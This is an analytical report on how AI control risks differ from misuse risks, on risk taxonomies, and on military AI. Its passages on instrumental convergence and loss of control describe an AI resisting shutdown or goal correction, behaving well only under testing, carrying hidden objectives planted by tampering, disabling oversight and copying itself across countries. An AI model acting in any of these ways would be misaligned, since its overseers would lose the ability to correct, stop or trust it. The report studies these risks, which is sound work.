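# Control Risks and Misuse Risks of Artificial Intelligence, and When Military Use Becomes an Existential Threat

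## What separates a control risk from a misuse risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to large-scale harm in two different ways. A misuse risk is the risk that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. A control risk is the risk that an AI system pursues something nobody intended and that people cannot correct it. Governments and companies can respond to misuse by restricting access to a system or punishing those who abuse it, but these measures help little when a system does damage while well-meaning people are using it. Military use is hard to place in either category, because armed forces buy weapons to do harm but need them to harm only the intended targets.

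Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, distinguished the two risks in an interview for Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). People can misuse any technology, he said, but very advanced AI could also "misuse itself, as it were". He had in mind an artificial agent that is highly capable of achieving its own objectives, which differ from what people want. If humans then work towards one outcome and the system towards another, the system may win, even if it never comes to hate people or decides to rebel.

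The control problem, which Bostrom also calls the alignment problem, is how to get a highly capable AI system to do what its makers intend and remain correctable by them. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or operators intend, where an operator is the person or organisation directing the system in use. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system whose actions matter. A misaligned system with a working off switch is a nuisance and may be expensive. *Rogue AIs* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent with an unintended goal need not be a problem while people have enough power to prevent the harm. It also describes a slow route to loss of control, in which people hand more and more work to groups of AI systems that start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later, when nobody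 may be able to take the work back.

### Two agency problems

Bostrom had set out a fuller version in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts from the economics of delegation, in which an agent does a task on behalf of a principal. John Danaher (2014), in a commentary on the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives the example of a buyer who has no time to look at houses and hires someone to do it. The agent wants the fee and will never live in the house, and the buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent visited or how hard the agent bargained. Problems arise when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the agent also knows more. Shareholders have the same problem with company managers, and one common answer is to pay the managers partly in shares.

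An AI project contains this arrangement twice. In the first case, a sponsor hires scientists and programmers, who may not act in the sponsor's interest. Bostrom calls this the first principal–agent problem and regards it as ordinary. People have long experience with disloyal employees, and managers can run background checks, use software that records every change to the program, and appoint several independent monitors. These measures cost money and slow the work, so a project on a tight budget may skimp on them.

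The second principal–agent problem is between the project and the system it has built. It arises mainly once the system is in operation, and Bostrom thinks it needs new techniques because the usual way of establishing trust in a machine fails. Engineers normally test a technology in the laboratory, try it on a small scale, then introduce it gradually, stopping if something goes wrong. Good performance in the trials is evidence of good performance later. But a system capable of strategic planning could behave well because it is being tested, in which case its record would be weak evidence of how it would behave afterwards. Bostrom concludes that developers must have a control method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, meaning vastly more intelligent than any human, because they may be unable to impose one later.

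The economist Robin Hanson has also used the comparison with delegation, but to argue against catastrophic AI scenarios, an objection that *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* discusses. Economists have long studied agency problems, and they measure the cost to the principal as agency rents. Hanson reads this work as strong evidence against costs as high as a catastrophic scenario implies. His objection is a good one where an AI system is in roughly the position of an employee, whom a principal can dismiss or sue. It has less force against Bostrom's second problem, which concerns an agent that no one can dismiss or sue, because economists have had no such agent to study.

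### Wiener and Good

This worry predates Bostrom's terms for it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Speed troubled him most, because a fast machine may finish its task before anyone understands how it works, and an off switch is useless to people who do not yet know that they should press it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a process they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose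 put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener thought it likely that militaries would use learning machines to program the decision to launch in a push-button war. The machines would have to learn from war games, because enough real experience to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory did not match the country's actual goals, the machine might well settle on a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but destroyed the nation. Wiener also doubted that a servant could be both intelligent and completely subservient, as slaveholders want.

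The statistician Irving John Good (1965) opened the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By an ultraintelligent machine he meant one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition states the whole control problem, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

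### Why a capable system might resist correction

Wiener and Good did not explain why a machine with the wrong purpose would keep that purpose when its makers try to correct it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) offers an argument in two steps, one about goals and one about means.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Because this skill can serve any end, he argues, an agent could be as clever or as dull as you like and still have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph. Even a system that plans superbly might lack whatever faculty it takes to see that counting grains of sand is a poor use of its time, or to grasp moral facts and act on them. The thesis could therefore hold even if moral facts exist and a fully rational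 being would have to act on them.

He acknowledges that the thesis has limits. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more serious limit is that the thesis concerns only what is logically possible, not how likely any given goal is in a system that somebody builds. He does think, though, that developers would find it easier to build in a goal like calculating the digits of pi than anything resembling human values.

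The step about means is that certain things help with almost any goal. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and credits two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Hendrycks and colleagues repeat, a machine with the task of fetching coffee cannot fetch it once someone has switched the machine off, so it has a reason to keep running even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. An agent also has a reason to keep its current goals. It ranks its options by those goals, and if its makers rewrite them, a future agent will spend its efforts on something else, which is a loss by the current goals. Money, computing power, better tools and more knowledge are useful for almost any goal, so an agent has reason to acquire them too.

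To correct a system, people switch it off or change its goal, and both actions set back whatever the system currently pursues. A little arithmetic brings out the conditions. Suppose a system would achieve its present goal with probability *p* if people left it alone, and with a lower probability *q* after correction. An attempt to resist works with probability *s* and lowers the chance of achieving the goal by *c*, because it uses up effort and may provoke a harsher response. Resistance then serves the goal whenever

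*s* (*p* − *q*) > *c*.

If *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.05, a weak system with a one per cent chance (*s*) of getting away with not cooperating gains 0.008 and loses 0.05, so cooperation is the better policy. If the system becomes stronger and *s* rises to one half, the gain is 0.4, which exceeds the loss even though the system's goal has not changed. Bostrom warns that a system that cooperates because cooperation serves its goal may stop as soon as its situation changes.

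Giving an AI system a modest goal offers less protection than one might hope. A system asked for 32 paperclips that maximises its chance of success can make them, count them, and then keep counting in case it has made a mistake. Each check adds less than the one before, but the system has no reason to stop if further checking has no downside for it. However, Bostrom lists situations in which an agent would willingly change its goals. For instance, potential partners might be able to inspect those goals and deal only with agents that honour commitments for their own sake. Agents that face rivals of similar power, or that lack technology for gathering resources easily, may also find that gathering more is not worth the effort.

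*Superintelligence 13*, a post from a reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes two writers who doubted that correcting an AI would be so hard. Brian Clegg, in a mostly favourable review of the book, was not sure that Bostrom had given enough thought to pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly considered correction an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and if one did, they would reprogram it. Such a case came in 2016, when Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Tay was writing hateful posts in less than 24 hours. Microsoft then took it offline, which supports Kelly's confidence in correction. In the terms of the inequality, Clegg and Kelly assume that *s* stays close to zero. That was a safe assumption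 for the systems of their day. Wiener's point about speed is the main reason not to extend it indefinitely, because people can shut a system down in time only if they realize soon enough that they should.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) complain in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that AI safety researchers mostly describe the risk of losing control in rather vague terms and argue for it a priori, from general principles. This fairly describes the 2012 paper, which contains no experiment and deals with a hypothetical superintelligence. The paper establishes that a coherent path leads from a wrong goal to resistance, but only cases and experiments can settle how far any existing system goes along that path.

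### Two questions for sorting cases

Two questions mostly separate control risks from misuse risks: did a person want the harm, and would perfect obedience to the operator have prevented it? This report uses them to compare the cases that follow, and they don't come from Bostrom or the other authors named so far. Obedience here means doing what the operator actually wanted, whatever the literal instruction was. By the literal standard, Wiener's bottle factory obeyed perfectly. He compared his machines to the literal-minded magic of folk tales, which grants the wish as spoken and ruins the person who made it.

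| Did a person want the harm? | Would perfect obedience to the operator have prevented it? | Kind of harm | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Misuse | A swindler has a chatbot write letters that cheat pensioners out of their savings. |
| No | Yes | Control failure | A bottle factory keeps producing until the unsold stock ruins its owner. |
| Yes | Yes | An outsider exploits a control failure | A burglar shouts a command through the letterbox, and a voice-operated lock opens the door. |
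| No | No | Honest mistake, or structural risk | A navigation app finds each driver the fastest route, and they all end up in the same village street. |

The Tay case resembles a burglary through a faulty lock. The people who taught the chatbot hateful language wanted the result, but Microsoft, its operator, did not. This kind of harm can be addressed by going after the intruder or repairing the lock. The jam in the village is an example of structural risk, which arises from incentives and competition among actors even though none of them wants the harm. Nobody wants the harm either when a householder orders a robot to mix two cleaning fluids without knowing that they give off a poisonous gas. The cause is simpler in that case, because the operator made a factual mistake and the robot obeyed.

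A single AI system can pose both a misuse risk and a control risk. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a malicious person might deliberately build an AI system that seeks power, give it ambitious goals and supervise it very little. If the system does what its owner wanted and then goes on to do much more, it makes sense to classify each harm separately. The harm the owner wanted is misuse, and any harm beyond that is a control failure.

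Whether a risk is a control risk or a misuse risk can also depend on who counts as the operator. A commercial chatbot that refuses to help a poisoner disobeys its user but follows the company that made it. If it had obeyed the user, someone might have died. Obedience to the operator is therefore a useful test of where a harm came from, but a poor guide to how developers should build a system.

### Control first, then whose purposes

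Ford also pointed out in the interview that people who discuss the control problem tend to say the machine might not do what "we" want, as if humanity had one set of wishes. Bostrom answered that he was breaking a large problem into smaller ones. The technical part is to get an AI system to follow any human values at all, namely those of its developers. He said people can "squabble over whose values" should guide the technology only if they have solved that part first. Even then, they still have to find a way to use the technology peacefully and for everyone's benefit.

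A perfectly obedient system would therefore remove the control risk but not the misuse risk, and it may even make misuse worse. Someone planning an attack with an unreliable weapon has to consider that it might fail or strike his own side, which presumably deters some people. Making the weapon more reliable weakens that deterrent. Swindlers likewise benefit when a chatbot follows instructions more faithfully.

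Bostrom's order, which puts control first, also holds only for systems strong enough to take the decision out of human hands, because people could then no longer argue over whose purposes the system serves. People control a weaker system from the start, so that argument begins as soon as somebody buys it. An army can do terrible things with a targeting program before anyone solves the control problem.

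### Global and existential catastrophe

The severity of a harm is separate from its cause. A global catastrophe is a very large loss of life across several regions, though authors disagree on how large. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), put the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to Seth Baum's review of the book (2009). Ten million is about one in 800 people alive today. Both world wars killed more people than that, and humanity recovered.

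An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The loss must be permanent, so the number of deaths alone doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A war that killed hundreds of millions could fall short of the definition if the survivors rebuilt, while a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might meet it with far fewer deaths. People in the field use the term lock-in for a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse.

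"Potential" is ambiguous, though. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves surveys the rival definitions and discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. If a war left the survivors a one-in-ten chance of ever rebuilding, their potential would remain, since they might succeed, but the expected value of the future would have fallen by roughly nine tenths. A military disaster could easily leave the world in that condition, and whether it counted as an existential catastrophe would then depend on which definition was used.

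Ord also writes about risk factors, which make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one themselves. The standard example is war between great powers, which is a risk factor if existential catastrophe is more likely in a world with such a war than in one without it.

The distinction between a catastrophe and a risk factor is relevant to a brief exchange in the 2018 interview. Ford asked whether Bostrom's worries about machine intelligence all depended on artificial general intelligence, a system with the broad learning and planning ability of a human being, and on the superintelligence that might follow it. Ford suggested that the risks of narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, were probably significant but not what Bostrom would call existential. "That's correct," Bostrom replied. But he did not think narrow systems were harmless. He hoped the world would avoid an arms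 race in killer robots, and he doubted that a human in the loop would change much if the job amounted to a 19-year-old pressing a red button whenever the word "Fire" appeared on a screen. He added that surveillance and the management of data flows might matter as much for the long-term outcome of civilisation as drones that kill people.

Military uses of AI are the hardest test of Bostrom's claim. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) argue in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that military conflict could cause a global catastrophe today because of the way AI and nuclear weapons intersect. They and Bostrom can both be right, since a global catastrophe need not be an existential one. But a nuclear war between great powers would also be a risk factor for existential catastrophe, so a narrow system that made such a war more likely would raise that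 risk even if it could never cause an existential catastrophe directly. Bostrom's two-word answer does not distinguish between causing an existential catastrophe directly and making one more likely.

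## How governments and laboratories classify AI risks

Governments, AI companies and academic researchers have published schemes for classifying AI risks. Nearly every scheme has a class for misuse, and most have one for loss of control, but they differ over what else to include and where to put military use. These differences matter in practice because a company tests for the risks on its own list, and a regulator can enforce rules only for the systems that a law covers.

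An invented example helps to compare the schemes. An army orders an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to cut the power to an enemy radar station but spare a nearby hospital. The agent brings down the whole regional grid because that is the fastest way to cut the station's power. The radar shuts down, as the army wanted, but the hospital also loses power and patients die. By the two questions about wanting and obedience, the attack on the radar is misuse, although the army would reject the word, and the deaths in the hospital are a control failure.

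### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains the closest thing to an official scheme for classifying AI risks. It grew out of an initiative by the governments at the first AI Safety Summit. More than 100 independent experts wrote it, with advice from a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and several international organisations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, which came out on 3 February 2026, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

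The report sorts risks by how the harm comes about. In misuse, which it also calls malicious use, "actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". In malfunctions, systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". Systemic risks come from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the same three classes.

The 2026 edition discusses fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons under malicious use. It lists unreliable performance and loss of control as malfunctions, and damage to labour markets and to human autonomy as systemic risks. War is not one of these eight topics, although the report discusses hackers with links to states under cyberattacks. The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. A program that only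 recognises tanks in aerial photographs is therefore outside its scope, even if its use leads to many deaths.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that its classes are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive, and its section on loss of control shows the overlap. Somebody might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. Some users who have grown attached to AI systems may also want to free them from restrictions for ethical reasons. In all these cases a person wants the result and the system obeys, so they count as misuse under the two questions. The report still discusses them under malfunctions, because they end with a system outside anyone's control.

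*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) makes the opposite choice and classifies the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use. Both choices are reasonable. Police looking for the culprit would prefer to classify the release as malicious use, while engineers who have to stop the agent face much the same task whether somebody released it on purpose or by accident.

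Tampering is another case that mixes misuse and control risks. An attacker interferes with a model's development so that it will pursue a hidden objective, and the operator unknowingly ends up with a disobedient system. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established whether an attacker could do this to a real product. The report discusses tampering among cyberattacks, which is reasonable because an attacker wants the harm. For the operator, though, tampering is also a control failure, and better control over what a model learns would help to prevent it.

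### The EU code and Google DeepMind's four classes

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU AI Act. It lists four risks for the most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

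All four entries count as "systemic risks" under EU law, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies a terrorist's use of a chatbot as a malicious-use risk. According to a footnote in the report, the Act uses "systemic risks" for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, whatever the cause. The code's list therefore mixes categories based on the cause of a harm with categories based on its subject. For example, a cyberattack counts as cyber offence whether a criminal ordered it or an AI agent started it without being asked.

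In 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a scheme that classifies AI risks only by cause. Its four categories are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misuse occurs when a user has the system do harm against the developer's intent. Misalignment occurs when the system itself knowingly does harm the developer did not intend. A mistake is harm the system causes without knowing it will. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

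The line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the system knew. The agent that blacked out the hospital was misaligned if its plan showed that the army wanted the hospital spared, but it made a mistake if it relied on an old map of the grid on which the hospital had a separate supply. A better map would prevent the mistake, but would only help a misaligned agent do what nobody asked for more efficiently. Investigators may struggle to tell the cases apart, because a system's account of its own reasoning could be false.

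DeepMind's definition of misuse also fits military AI awkwardly, because it covers only uses that go against the developer's intent. An army that builds its own system and uses it as planned has not misused it in this sense, however terrible the result.

### NAVER's two classes, and what replaced them

NAVER, a South Korean internet company, once had the simplest scheme. Its *AI Safety Framework* (2024) divided the harms that worry people into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and misuse as using AI systems to develop hazardous biochemical weapons or otherwise using them against their original purpose. Neither definition fits the blackout, because a regional power cut does not disempower the species, and the army built the agent to attack power supplies, so this was its original purpose.

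NAVER had a separate procedure for each class. To watch for loss of control, it planned to assess its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, with the computing power used in training as a rough indicator. To manage misuse, it asked what a system was for and how badly it needed safeguards:

| | Little need for safeguards | Great need for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
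| **General purpose** | Release it and monitor it | Hold it back until safeguards work |
| **Special purpose** | Give access only to authorised users | Do not release it |

The separate procedures make sense if the danger of losing control grows mainly with a system's capability, while the danger of misuse depends on its purpose and on who can access it. They are also a good practical reason to keep the two classes apart, because a measure such as restricting access to authorised users does not stop a system from disobeying those users.

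The company soon needed more than two classes to cover its everyday problems. A post by CLOVA (2024), NAVER's AI brand, listed technological limitations, such as false answers and training on biased data, alongside the original two. NAVER replaced the scheme in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) names three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three things to protect them from: threats to life and physical safety, economic harm and unjust discrimination, which gives nine combinations. The framework builds on the old misuse class and does not mention loss of control. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework*, reported that the company was extending its attention from technical models to services and user experience.

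The nine cells classify harm by who suffers it and what they lose, not by its cause. A customer's loss of 100 dollars goes into the same cell whether a fraudulent shop stole the money or a faulty shopping agent wasted it, though the first case calls for the police and the second for a software repair. NAVER tests whether its services operate as intended, so it could still discover a disobedient agent. But the company is dropping the class of risk that concerns systems acting on their own just as it introduces agents that act on a user's behalf, which make that class more relevant.

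### Who is responsible?

A paper by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside from the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, lists four sources of catastrophic risk and the type of cause behind each: malicious use (intentional), an AI race (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Organisational risks are accidents in which a weak safety culture lets a complex system fail, as in the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. An AI laboratory could, for example, leak a dangerous model or let someone steal it. Rogue AIs are systems that people cannot control because of the systems' goals.

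Hendrycks and colleagues put autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare under the AI race, and propaganda, censorship and surveillance under malicious use. A government might order all of these, but the classification depends on what has to change to reduce each risk. A government that buys autonomous weapons because it fears a rival's may prefer a world in which neither side has them, but it can act on that preference only if the rival does too. A government that censors its own citizens usually wants the censorship for its own sake.

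*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also argues that malicious people, competitive pressure and organisational accidents are hazards of many high-risk technologies, and that only rogue AI is unique to AI. This is a good reason to study control separately, because nuclear engineers and biologists have no ready-made methods for handling a technology that works against its operators. It doesn't show that rogue AI is the most likely of the four to cause a catastrophe, and the familiar hazards have already killed a great many people.

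*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies AI risks to whole societies by accountability. It uses fault trees, with which safety engineers trace a failure back through a series of yes-or-no conditions to avoid missing a possible cause. The categories depend on whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were united, and whether they acted deliberately. Critch and Russell concede that a classification can cover every case without being useful. For example, sorting AI disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover them all but tell us nothing useful about them.

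The tree has six branches:

- **Diffusion of responsibility**: nobody in particular is mainly responsible. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and took over a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market in minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.
- **Bigger than expected**: a technology has a much larger effect than its makers foresaw. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a company generates hate speech to train a filter, and the collection leaks onto the internet.
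- **Worse than expected**: a technology meant to have a large benefit does harm instead. In another story, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous about other people, and a large part of the population gradually becomes distrustful.
- **Wilful indifference**: the makers could have known about the harm and did not care enough to stop it.
- **Criminal weaponisation**: criminals turn a technology into a weapon, for instance by loading delivery drones with explosives.
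- **State weaponisation**: a state uses AI in war or to oppress people.

Critch and Russell put states in a separate branch because the remedies differ. Developers can try to lock a dangerous function inside a program so that thieves cannot extract it. Critch and Russell expect such methods to work against states without strong AI laboratories, but a state with such laboratories can build whatever it wants. They suggest reducing that state's reasons to fight, perhaps with AI tools that help governments negotiate or share control of powerful systems, though they admit that this is unlikely to succeed.

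Five of the six branches depend on what a technology's creators intended, whereas the two questions depend on what its operator wanted. The difference is small when one company both builds and runs a system, but large when an army buys software and uses it in a way the contractor would have objected to. The branches also overlap in practice. Critch and Russell place Microsoft's Tay chatbot under harms worse than expected, or perhaps under criminal weaponisation.

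The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects risks from dozens of earlier classifications and records whether a person or an AI system causes each one, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm comes before or after deployment. The first edition, from 2024, attributed about half of its several hundred risks to AI systems and about a third to people. Intentional and unintentional causes each made up a little over a third, and the remainder had no clear intent. These counts reflect how often risks appear in the earlier classifications, not how likely they are.

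With the blackout, the schemes diverge as follows:

| Scheme | The radar station | The deaths in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, if an act of war counts as malicious | Malfunction, but no loss of control if the army can easily stop the agent |
| EU code of practice | Cyber offence | Cyber offence, and loss of control if the army cannot direct or stop the agent |
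| Google DeepMind | No misuse if the army built the agent for this | Misalignment or mistake, depending on what the agent knew |
| NAVER, 2024 | Neither class | Neither class |
| NAVER, 2026 | No obvious cell | Life and physical safety of members of society |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | AI race or organisational risk, depending on why the army was careless |
| Critch and Russell | State weaponisation | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference if the makers knew of the fault |

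The classifications differ more on the radar station case, where everything went as planned, than on the hospital case. Calling an intended military attack misuse requires deciding whether the army was entitled to make it, and no classification of AI systems can settle that. The hospital case raises questions of fact that an investigation could in principle answer: what the agent knew, whether the army could stop it, and what its makers had noticed in testing.

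### The structural objection

Some critics think classifying risks by intent leaves out the most important causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that the field had come to divide risks into misuse and accidents. They defined misuse risks as those involving people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accident risks as those involving harm from systems that behave in unintended ways. They objected that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the system or the system fails. Earlier steps may offer better chances to prevent the harm.

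They worry that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making states afraid that an enemy could destroy their weapons in a first strike. Their historical comparison is the European railway network in 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent interpretation this helped to turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed, but if that interpretation is right, the network made war more likely while running as its designers intended, without anyone having to misuse it.

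Incentives can also cause what looks like a technical accident. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency brake. Commentators at first blamed the car's computer vision, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers had feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

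Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose a test for structural risk: would the danger remain about the same if one person or organisation behaved better? A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose five companies could each release an unsafe system, and one release is enough to create a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If each company independently holds back with probability *h*, the chance of disaster is

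0.1 × (1 − *h*⁵).

With *h* at one half, the risk is 9.7 per cent. If one company becomes perfectly responsible and never releases, the other four still leave a risk of 9.4 per cent. If all five instead raise *h* to 0.9, the risk falls to 4.1 per cent. A regulator that makes every company somewhat more careful therefore reduces the risk much more than a campaign that completely reforms one. The problem is harder between countries, because no world authority can require them all to be more careful.

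AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he writes, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He objects mainly to presenting "accident" and "misuse" as the only choices. He also objects to "accident" because it suggests that the people responsible could not have foreseen the harm, and to "misuse" because it suggests a supervillain.

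Several people who replied to Krueger's post thought he had misread the word "accident". Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. In his view, it was the word "structural" that excused everyone, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he still feared that talk of accidents would lead people to ask developers to take more care and to forget the incentives pushing them to take less.

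This part of the dispute is about words. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave a more substantial reply. He asked what Krueger would call the difference between an AI system that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and one that kills everyone as they wanted. He said newcomers tend to assume that a warning about AI is about deliberate killing, even after he has insisted 25 times that it isn't. Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, added the case of a would-be dictator whose AI system escapes his control. Bensinger would count the result as an accident because the man's wishes made no difference to what happened.

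Byrnes and Bensinger are right that the difference between accidents and misuse is real. Anyone deciding whether to spend money on making systems more obedient needs to know which of the two they face, since obedience does not prevent harm that the operator wants. But Byrnes also conceded that some cases fit neither category. In his example, two countries fight a war with highly capable AI systems on both sides, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Each side's system does what its generals asked, and neither side need be a villain.

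Much of the conflict disappears if structure is treated as a separate question about each case instead of a third category beside control and misuse. Those two categories identify whose purpose the harm served, while the structural question is why people were in a position where the harm was likely. For example, a misaligned system can escape because its developer rushed to beat a competitor. This is a control failure with a structural cause, and either better engineering or a slower race could have prevented it. The war in Byrnes's example has a structural cause but no control failure, so only changes in how the two countries deal with each other would have helped.

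Krueger offers little support for his "large majority". He presents the post as quick thoughts and does not estimate the share of risk from each cause. In 2021 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance on a similar question. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among several scenarios, including war, misuse, AI systems gaining power and people gradually losing influence. The respondents disagreed widely, and most were very unsure of their answers. The survey records what specialists believed before ChatGPT existed, and it cannot settle what share of the risk is structural, since a war or an AI takeover could each have structural causes.

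### What counts as losing control

The meaning of "loss of control" also varies, though the term sounds more definite than "structural risk". NAVER's old definition required that the human species be disempowered. The EU code requires only that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition keeps this wording in its summary, but its chapter on loss of control defines the term as a situation in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

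Suppose an AI agent copies itself to computers in several countries, and governments could remove it by shutting down much of the internet for a week. The 2025 definition does not cover this case because there is a clear path to regaining control, but the definition in the 2026 chapter does because that path is extremely costly. NAVER would not have counted the case unless the agent went on to take power from humanity. Under the EU code, it would count once people could no longer reliably shut the agent down.

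*The Loss of Control Playbook*, a 2025 report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no agreed definition of loss of control that governments and companies could act on. It proposed degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how long it lasts. Degrees suit the subject better than a single threshold, because the strictest definition would leave out the early stages, when authorities could still intervene, while the loosest would count every chatbot that ignores an instruction as an emergency.

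A deeper disagreement is over whether loss of control requires an AI system to take control from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In the active form, systems undermine human control, for example by disabling oversight or concealing their actions. In the passive form, people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions of society that they can no longer manage without it. The report concentrates on the active form and deals with part of the passive form under risks to human autonomy, which belong to its systemic class, so "loss of control" falls under two of its classes.

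Critch and Russell call their story about the passive form the production web. Companies buy software to help managers and find that it can do the managers' jobs. Firms that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, so they either automate or fail. Eventually a group of automated companies in mining, construction, freight and manufacturing can supply one another without outside help. They continue to make cheap and useful products, and nobody can be sure whether they still serve humanity. By the time people agree that the companies do harm, everyone depends on them for basic needs, and the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

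In the story, the companies pursue a mix of profit, size and status that their software learned by imitating human executives. No AI system has to rebel, and no single company takes over the world. The story is fiction, and its ending assumes that governments fail to act during years of visible change. The earlier steps are more ordinary, because each firm has a reason to automate when its competitors do, and no firm can stop the whole economy from automating. People can therefore lose control even if no AI system tries to gain it, so checking whether AI systems are scheming is an incomplete test for loss of control.

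The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for active loss of control: a system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. On evidence published before December 2025, the report judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities but could not yet cause loss of control. Some experts thought human extinction was a plausible result, while others expected that systems would never become capable enough or that monitoring would catch them in time.

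The opportunity condition matters most for armed forces because it is the one commanders decide. It depends on how critical the connected systems are, what resources and channels the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A chatbot that recommends films scores low on all three. The agent in the blackout had access to a power grid and permission to attack part of it. An army that gives an AI system such access therefore raises the risk of losing control, even if the system is no more capable than a civilian one and no more inclined to disobey.

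### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

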